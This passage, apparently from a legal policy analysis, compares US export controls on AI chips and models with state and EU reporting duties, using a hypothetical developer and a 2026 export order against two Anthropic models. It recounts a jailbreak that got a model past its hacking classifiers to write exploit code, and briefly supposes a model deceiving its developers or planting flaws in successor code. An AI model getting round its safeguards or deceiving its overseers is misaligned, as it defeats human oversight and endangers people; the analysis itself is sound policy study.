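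BIS also says that some past rentals were illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now reads this to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Suppose a Japanese data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company. Those 600 chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but they make up 60% of the capacity. On BIS's reading, whoever exported the chips for that purpose may already have broken the law and should report itself.

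Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about these earlier deals contestable. An exporter could reasonably have thought renting was allowed, especially since BIS had said for years that providing computing power was not an export.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these countries. An exception covers recipients with an American parent company if the supplier files monthly reports. Other parts of the rule make it harder for Chinese companies to design their own advanced chips and have foreign factories make them.

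### The short-lived control on weights

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly in its last week. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer hasn't published) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 allies and denial elsewhere, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

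The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered Fernhill's model, trained with 3×10^26 operations. Fernhill could have expected permission to copy the weights to Germany, but it would not have been allowed to copy them to China. In most other countries, such as Brazil, it could have stored them only in a data centre that met strict rules on cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. These rules would also have given the weights some protection against theft.

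The control extended to weights that foreign developers produced with certain American chips. BIS also expected American cloud companies to ask customers training models on their computers whether they intended to export those models. If a customer exported the weights without a licence, the cloud company might have aided a violation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

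The rule exempted open weights entirely. A control on published files would have been hard to enforce and would probably have raised free-speech problems. But under the exemption, a developer could publish a model without a licence even if it was more capable than models that needed one, so a model's danger didn't determine whether the control applied.

Exporters never had to comply with the control on weights. In May 2025, shortly before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule formally removed it, though some later accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat the May 2025 announcement as the rescission.

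No entry on the control list now specifically covers model weights. They probably still count as technology, so Fernhill would need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or to a foreign military-intelligence agency. But it could probably sell a copy to an ordinary company in Shanghai without one. Fernhill is unlikely to do this because the weights are its most valuable asset, and if BIS heard about a sale, it could send a letter to block it. Still, it is strange that renting a few hundred chips can now require a licence when exporting a model trained on 100,000 chips usually doesn't.

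BIS could fill this gap without bringing back the whole Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish which technical features of a model concern the government. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence.

### Using a model over the internet

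When a customer in Berlin sends a prompt to Fernhill's model in California, the weights stay in California and only text crosses the border. Three BIS opinions on cloud services suggest that this is not an export. Their reasoning follows from rules designed around the movement of goods and data. *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (Villasenor, 2011) identified these rules early on as a poor fit for the cloud.

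In the earliest opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider wasn't sending the user any goods, software or technology. The provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality either. Sending restricted software or instructions along with the service would still be an export. An American provider also needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries.

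In its 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud company didn't need deemed-export licences for the foreign IT administrators who ran its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013). The company's customers were responsible for the data they chose to store there.

The 2014 opinion is the closest to an AI service. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found no export of software when foreign customers used programs on an American server without downloading them, but added that there might be an export of technology. This could matter a lot for a chatbot, because if Fernhill's model gave a user in Iran detailed instructions for making a controlled aircraft part, the answer might itself be controlled technology, even if access to the model was not an export.

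These opinions are harder to defend as policy now than when BIS wrote them. Using an accounting program online doesn't give someone a way to build the program, but access to an AI model is enough to train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. That is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the existing law already covers access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless treated access to two Anthropic models as an export.

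The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to give BIS clearer authority to require licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The government would have to determine that their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

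Passing the bill would not restrict anyone immediately, because BIS would still have to write rules. BIS would also have to decide which models are controlled items, since the bill extends existing controls and the list of controlled items has no entry for models. Chips are already on the list, so they would be simpler.

BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but then issued the November rule without it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of that rule. Limiting chip sales to a data centre is ordinary export control, but requiring an operator to get a licence to keep serving existing customers is much closer to regulating a service, and a court might treat the two differently. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the cloud opinions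 considerably without entirely overturning them.

The November rule may also affect access to models indirectly. Holland & Knight point out that BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company if a data centre's customer uses that power to supply the company with an AI model. If Fernhill rented more than 12 million TPP in Japan to run its model for Chinese businesses, the data centre's operator and the chip supplier might need licences. If Fernhill served the same businesses from California, the rule wouldn't apply.

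### What exporters have to tell BIS

Export controls also require companies to give the government information, starting with the licence application. For example, a company applying to export an H200 chip to China must list any remote users who are based in one of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia, or whose ultimate parent is based in one. It must also show that the recipient will screen its customers to keep out unauthorised users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring a report on each delivery or limiting who may use the chips.

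Exporters generally have to keep records of their transactions for five years and hand them over if BIS asks. The November rule also makes chip suppliers collect information about their customers' customers. BIS expects a supplier to obtain records of a data centre's checks on its clients, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

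The monthly reports on chips for American-owned recipients in the five newly controlled countries are the closest thing to the quarterly filings in the state laws. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists their contents, which include:

- the parties and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any other end users
- the product, its classification and its TPP
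- the quantity and the transaction date

Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. If a supplier delivers 10,000 chips to Fernhill's data centre in Singapore in December 2026, it must report the delivery by 4 January 2027. BIS will then know how much computing power Fernhill has received and where, but not how Fernhill uses it. If Fernhill uses the chips to train a model that deceives its own developers, the supplier doesn't have to report that. The supplier also wouldn't have to report the delivery if Fernhill installed the chips in California.

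BIS asks for these details because it has to decide who may receive an item and then check that the item stays with them. Both tasks require information about owners, locations and quantities. Test results for a model would rarely help BIS decide whether a shipment of chips is likely to end up in China. BIS could ask for such results if a developer applied for a licence to export a model, and the developer would have a strong reason to cooperate. But it would get them only when someone wanted a licence, so it might learn nothing about a more dangerous model that its developer did not export.

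In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have come closer to covering models. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A cloud company may know how many chips a customer is using but very little about what the model can do. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, not ECRA, and BIS does not appear to have finalised it.

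### The European Union and China

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 works much like the American system. Exporters check a common list, which includes software and technology sent electronically, and apply to national authorities for licences. The list has no general entry for AI models. A model could still need a licence if it fit another entry, such as one for certain hacking software, or if the exporter knew the buyer wanted it for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The list generally leaves out software and technology already in the public domain.

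China has an Export Control Law for dual-use items and a separate catalogue of technologies that companies can't transfer abroad without permission. In 2020 the government added personalised recommendation algorithms and some speech and text technologies to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The catalogue does not seem to restrict large language models in general, and companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of some of China's best models for anyone to download.

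## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic and the voluntary federal review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an export control to cut off foreigners' access to two models that Anthropic had already released. Wilfully violating an export control is a crime, whereas developers were free to decline the review. By the end of the summer, however, it was much less clear that the review was voluntary.

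### What the executive order set up

Executive Order 14409 followed months of argument within the administration. In April, Anthropic had given a limited group of organisations a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and this changed the administration's approach to AI, according to Mondaq.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to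 choose. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days.

Suppose Fernhill wants some banks and power companies to have its next model from 18 May 2027, two weeks before the public release on 1 June. If the NSA had designated the model, officials could start testing it on 18 April, 30 days before these partners get it. The order doesn't cover what happens after the 30 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long the partners' early access lasts. Officials and a developer could in principle agree to keep a model from the public indefinitely.

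The test also covers only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. The paper suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

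The Commerce Department was already testing models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to their models since 2024, and many other leading laboratories agreed to do so in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. These arrangements are also voluntary, so they cover only companies that choose to take part, but they let officials run their own tests instead of relying on a written summary of the kind California receives.

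Section 3 of the executive order, which covers the review, ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics later accused the administration of contradicting this promise. It did so as a matter of policy, but the disclaimer restricts only what officials can do under Section 3. The Commerce Department kept all its powers under ECRA, the main export-control statute, and used them ten days after the executive order.

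### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

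At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents. The company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, who were still legally free to use them.

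The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. The government's position, as described by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, is that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official called the export control "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

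Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complaining that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

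Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the comparison is specific enough for others to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that had imposed the controls, tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

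The government could still have worried about further breaches of the safeguards. Someone had got past them within three days of the launch, and Anthropic expected that people would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The executive order had given agencies until 2 July to begin that work, and the controls ended on 30 June. The timing may be a coincidence, but the need for time to fix vulnerable systems is a more convincing reason for the order than the Amazon demonstration alone.

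### How the controls ended

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company's technical staff met officials almost every day at first, the Miami Herald reported. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed offline.

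On the same day, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI seems to have received only a request, with no licence requirement behind it, though the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

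On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's third letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and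 send them its threat reports before publication.

The government therefore gained information much like what a reporting duty would produce. However, no statute requires the arrangement, the public doesn't know its exact terms, and it applies to only one company. The Commerce Department has reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Reimposing it could cost the company far more than a $1 million fine in California.

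### The two legal grounds

The June letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS send an is-informed letter about specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence organisations in certain countries or be used for their work.

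The first provision is probably the better basis for a fast order. It expressly allows interim controls and mentions a letter to a single company as one method. But it applies only if the government has identified the technology as emerging or foundational. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the law requires first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The signatories included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who later sponsored competing bills on frontier AI.

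Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). No interagency review had taken place, and Kessler said none was required because is-informed letters don't follow the same procedure as licence applications. This fairly describes how BIS uses these letters under its ordinary rules, but it doesn't settle whether BIS can treat a model as an emerging technology without the process Congress set.

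### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. A paralegal in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract receives only a few paragraphs of text. If the paralegal were a Canadian visiting New York, the government would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code.

The government has an easier case with Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them work directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export law. But a control on the weights alone would not have affected customers, and it might have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

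The government's best argument for applying the order to customers is probably that access lets them gradually acquire the technology through distillation, which means training another model on a chatbot's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review expects the government to make this argument but doubts that it would succeed. The deemed-export rule excludes object code despite the risk of reverse engineering, so it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answers count as a release.

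Distillation also takes far more text than an ordinary customer receives. In the earlier example, another company used 10^13 tokens of Fernhill's answers. A customer who received a million tokens a day would need about 27,000 years to collect that much. Distilling a narrower skill, such as finding one type of software flaw, takes much less text. Still, limits on bulk use would remove most of this risk without cutting off the paralegal.

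Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the models' answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the models, and most of what they produce is nothing like attack code. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about that. Mayer Brown also notes that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or use.

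BIS's own opinions on cloud services and the House's January vote to give BIS clearer power over remote access also count against the government. Under the published rules, the government's case looks weak as applied to ordinary customers and much stronger as applied to engineers who handle the weights.

### Whether a rule about spies can cover every foreigner

The military-intelligence rule names certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it worldwide, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a hospital in Denmark. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

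The government could answer that a ban limited to the listed countries would have been easy to get around. A Chinese intelligence agency could use a front company in Paris or a stolen account in Denmark, and Anthropic had admitted that it couldn't reliably tell who its users were. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for seeing a risk.

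By that argument, BIS could require a licence to sell almost anything useful to a spy to any foreigner anywhere, since a spy could buy it through a front company. But the rule is about "specific" exports. The argument also doesn't explain why the letter left Americans free to use the models, since a Chinese agent can pretend to be American as easily as Danish. An export control is a strange way to address a danger that comes from anyone who knows the jailbreak, because it does nothing about criminals in the United States.

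It is not clear that other laws would have worked better. The Treasury Department enforces economic sanctions under a separate emergency-powers statute, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of that statute to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

### The Legion lawsuit

The first court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, as reported in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that the model's output was protected informational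 material.

Legion would have had a difficult case even with good arguments. Congress exempted ECRA decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company has to show that BIS acted wholly outside its powers or broke the Constitution. Judges also tend to be cautious about national security.

No judge ruled on these questions. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government withdrew the controls. Anthropic had complied with the order and negotiated. The government can use the same legal theory again, and if another company challenges it in court, the government may withdraw the order within days of the complaint, as it did after Legion sued.

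### The secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary review framework in early August. An official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August, a day before a White House meeting with the industry, but gave no details of the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that the White House then said it would keep the framework secret. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to the document.

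There are good reasons to keep the hacking test secret, but it is harder to think of a security reason for hiding how long a review takes or how a company becomes a trusted partner. De Mooy points out that for decades BIS has published the performance thresholds that determine whether a chip or an encryption product needs an export licence, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish a rough compute or capability threshold, so that developers at least know when to expect a review.

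A developer can refuse to take part in the framework. At the July hearing, however, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

### A cyber emergency or licensing without a statute

The case for the government starts with Anthropic's own statements about its technology. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, it argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly, and Fable 5 is the same kind of model with safeguards added. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports the security researcher Peter Girnus's argument that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. Officials then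 saw evidence of a flaw in those safeguards. Congress had passed no law designed for the situation, but a letter from BIS could take effect the same evening.

Some of the government's critics accept part of its case. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks that the action may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern or been disproportionate, but that it was not a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe.

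Critics argue that the administration has created a licensing system without asking Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on 26 June, the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without any agreed threshold. Kessler's remark at the hearing is probably the best evidence for this view, because a developer who believes that refusing a voluntary review could lead to a worldwide ban has little real choice.

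Some people suspected that the order stemmed from the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures, though that case did not concern the export order. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

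The first two views are compatible. Officials may have had a good reason to want Fable 5 offline for a few weeks and still have lacked the legal power to force it offline this way. The FRONTIER Act would give them that power through emergency orders, with deadlines and a way to challenge the orders in court.

Even a lawful order would have achieved less than it might seem, because foreigners can turn to models that Washington can't shut off. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights within days. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France had warned that American AI companies would suffer if their government could cut off access overnight.

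### The White House accord

The administration's next step was another voluntary arrangement, an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House on 29 September. It contained four commitments but no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, and the last column below compares them with what a reporting duty would provide.

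| Deadline | Commitment | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No required filing |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No required filing |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whatever the company announces |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | No required filing |
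| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | No required filing |

Compliance reports go to the company's own board. The task force can ask questions when it meets the companies, and they may choose to answer, but no dated commitment requires them to send it an audit report, a risk assessment or notice of an incident. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. If an auditor found in February that one of the six companies could not protect its weights from theft, that company could meet every deadline in the table without telling the government.

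## How the two kinds of regime differ, compared point by point

Fernhill could face reporting duties and an export control over the same model in the same week. The table's middle column covers the laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and the right-hand column covers American export controls.

| Point | Reporting duties | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell officials about risks from a developer's work | Keep items and technology from certain foreign places, people and uses |
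| Trigger | A compute threshold, a release, a calendar date or an incident | A planned export, a release of technology to a foreign national, or a letter from BIS |
| What the law regulates | The developer's activity | A transfer |
| Timing | Mostly after the event, though the EU wants notice of large training runs in advance | Before the transfer |
| Legal effect | The developer can go ahead without an answer | The exporter must wait for a licence |
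| Reach at home | Developers above the thresholds | Mainly foreign nationals' access to controlled technology |
| Reach abroad | Foreign developers with users in the jurisdiction | Foreign buyers, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology |
| What officials learn | Risk assessments, safeguards and incidents | Parties, destinations, quantities and uses |
| How public it is | Public rules, mostly confidential reports | Public regulations, private letters to single companies |
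| How to challenge it | Defend a case in court, or appeal against an EU fine | Appeal within the Commerce Department; courts hear only a few kinds of claim |

The difference in the last row affects what a company can do when it disagrees with the government. A developer that thinks California has misread SB 53 can carry on until the attorney general sues, and the state then has to prove its case. An exporter that thinks BIS has misread the law has to stop exporting before it argues its case. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in Business Standard, reports that the June letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Fable 5 was off the market for nearly three weeks, and no judge considered whether the order was lawful. This makes an export control very effective in an emergency, but damaging when officials are wrong.

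The two regimes also keep different things secret. Anyone can read California's reporting rules, but not the summaries that companies submit. When BIS sets a rule by writing to a single company, the rule itself is private. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that such enforcement decisions accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody designed. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) adds that unexplained letters push users towards rival suppliers. Neither criticism applies much to the ordinary chip rules, which BIS publishes.

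### Four events at Fernhill

The following events all take place in 2027, under the laws as they stood in December 2026.

Suppose Fernhill trains a model in Virginia and never releases it, but has it write most of the company's training code. The states would learn about this from the quarterly summaries if Fernhill had assessed the risk, but no state office could use the summary to make Fernhill stop. The European Commission might hear nothing, because the EU's rules may not cover a model that Fernhill never means to sell there. BIS would see less than the states, since nothing has left the country. It could try a letter barring foreign employees from the model, as it did at Anthropic, but American employees could keep using it, and the model could plant flaws in its successor's code regardless of the engineers' nationality.

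Suppose Fernhill sells a model through an API and, three months after the launch, opens it to customers in Vietnam and Kenya. It published a transparency report at the launch and sent a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. It files nothing new with the American states, because their release reports depend on whether the model is new, not on who uses it. Fernhill normally wouldn't report the change to BIS either, since the agency's published opinions treat the online use of software as a service. BIS could still try to cut off foreign customers overnight, using the untested legal theory from June. If one of the new customers were distilling the model into a competitor, Fernhill might notice in its logs, but the state laws wouldn't require it to report this.

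Fernhill might instead publish the model's weights. It may not need a new transparency report in the American states, because the model is already on sale and hasn't changed. Under the stricter EU code, Fernhill would have to update its Model Report, because publication would undermine any safety argument that relied on filters or on banning abusive users. The AI Office could order Fernhill to withdraw the model from the EU market, but by then thousands of people could have copies.

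BIS would have to act before the upload, so somebody would have to tell it about the plan. After the upload, the exception for published software and information would apply. Harvard Law Review suggests that this exception might even have covered Fable 5 because so many people had access to it, although Anthropic never published its weights. That seems doubtful, since Fable's users received answers, not the software. If a court accepted the argument, however, a developer could escape export controls by having enough customers.

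The last event is theft, as in the earlier example of Fernhill's stolen weights. The developer would report the theft to the AI Office within days and to California perhaps weeks later, but the thieves would already have a copy. Export law adds little because it depends on licence applications, which thieves would not submit.

Chip controls could only slightly limit what the thieves did next. If Fernhill's model has a trillion parameters in total and each takes up one byte, the weights fill a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the model. BIS's threshold for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies is equivalent to 758 H100s. Offering the stolen model to millions of customers would take far more chips, but a small group of hackers wouldn't need to do that.

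No American official has a clear power to forbid two of these, the internal use and the publication. These gaps are serious because developers often use their best models in-house before anyone else can, and nobody can undo a publication.

### How each regime can help the other

To write a sensible export control, BIS needs to know which capabilities are dangerous and who has them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that in June BIS relied on a tip passed on by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. If every large developer had been reporting hacking test results, officials could have checked whether Fable 5 was unusual. Anthropic's own comparison with other models came only after the order.

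Reports could also help officials target export controls more narrowly. Suppose they showed that three companies had models able to take over a water plant's control systems, and that one of the three had very poor security around its weights. BIS could require a licence to export the weights of any model with that capability, and make better security a condition of the licence. It would not need to cut off ordinary users abroad, such as a paralegal in Toronto.

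Information could also flow the other way. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, without mandatory reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It proposes reports on hardware stocks, capabilities and incidents. BIS already collects some of the hardware information from chip suppliers. In the earlier example, a supplier reported delivering 10,000 chips to Fernhill's data centre in Singapore. If they ran at the speed of Fernhill's other chips, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. If a company took a delivery like that and still hadn't filed anything as a frontier developer two years later, someone ought to ask what it was doing with the chips. At present, no law requires anyone to compare BIS's delivery records with the states' filings.

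Belfield would go further and allow only companies that take part in the reporting scheme to build up enough chips for a frontier training run. The threat of losing its chips would matter even to a developer unconcerned by a $1 million fine. But it could also make companies more guarded about what they report.

### Whether fear of a control leads to worse reports

Suppose Fernhill's safety team can spend either two days or two months testing whether its next model could break into a bank's computer systems. The longer test is more likely to find that it could. If managers expect that result to bring a worldwide licence requirement, they have a reason to choose the shorter test, and they can still report its result truthfully.

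*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other ways for a company to get a reassuring result, including giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, skipping relevant tests and leaving out key findings. It leaves open whether companies would tell the government if they found evidence of danger.

The June order gave developers some reason to worry. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use every time a vulnerability surfaces. But Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. If that is right, a developer that reports a flaw and fixes it quickly has much less to fear. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so other developers have to guess whether a vulnerability alone is enough to trigger such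 an order.

Nobody seems to have measured whether companies have disclosed less since then. They haven't stopped entirely, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in 39 days after the letter and Meta disclosed its own incident in August. But this is weak evidence, because Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and nobody can count the tests that companies decided not to run. State lawsuits may discourage candour at least as much as BIS does, since California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the break-in.

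*Sovereign by necessity* recommends liability protection for developers that disclose. This would help with fines and lawsuits, but no government could sensibly promise never to restrict a model because of something its developer reported. A government could promise not to punish a company for a flaw it reported promptly, and could publish the standard a flaw must meet before officials restrict a model. Fernhill's managers could then see that most bad results would lead to some engineering work rather than the loss of their foreign customers.

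### The chemical weapons precedent

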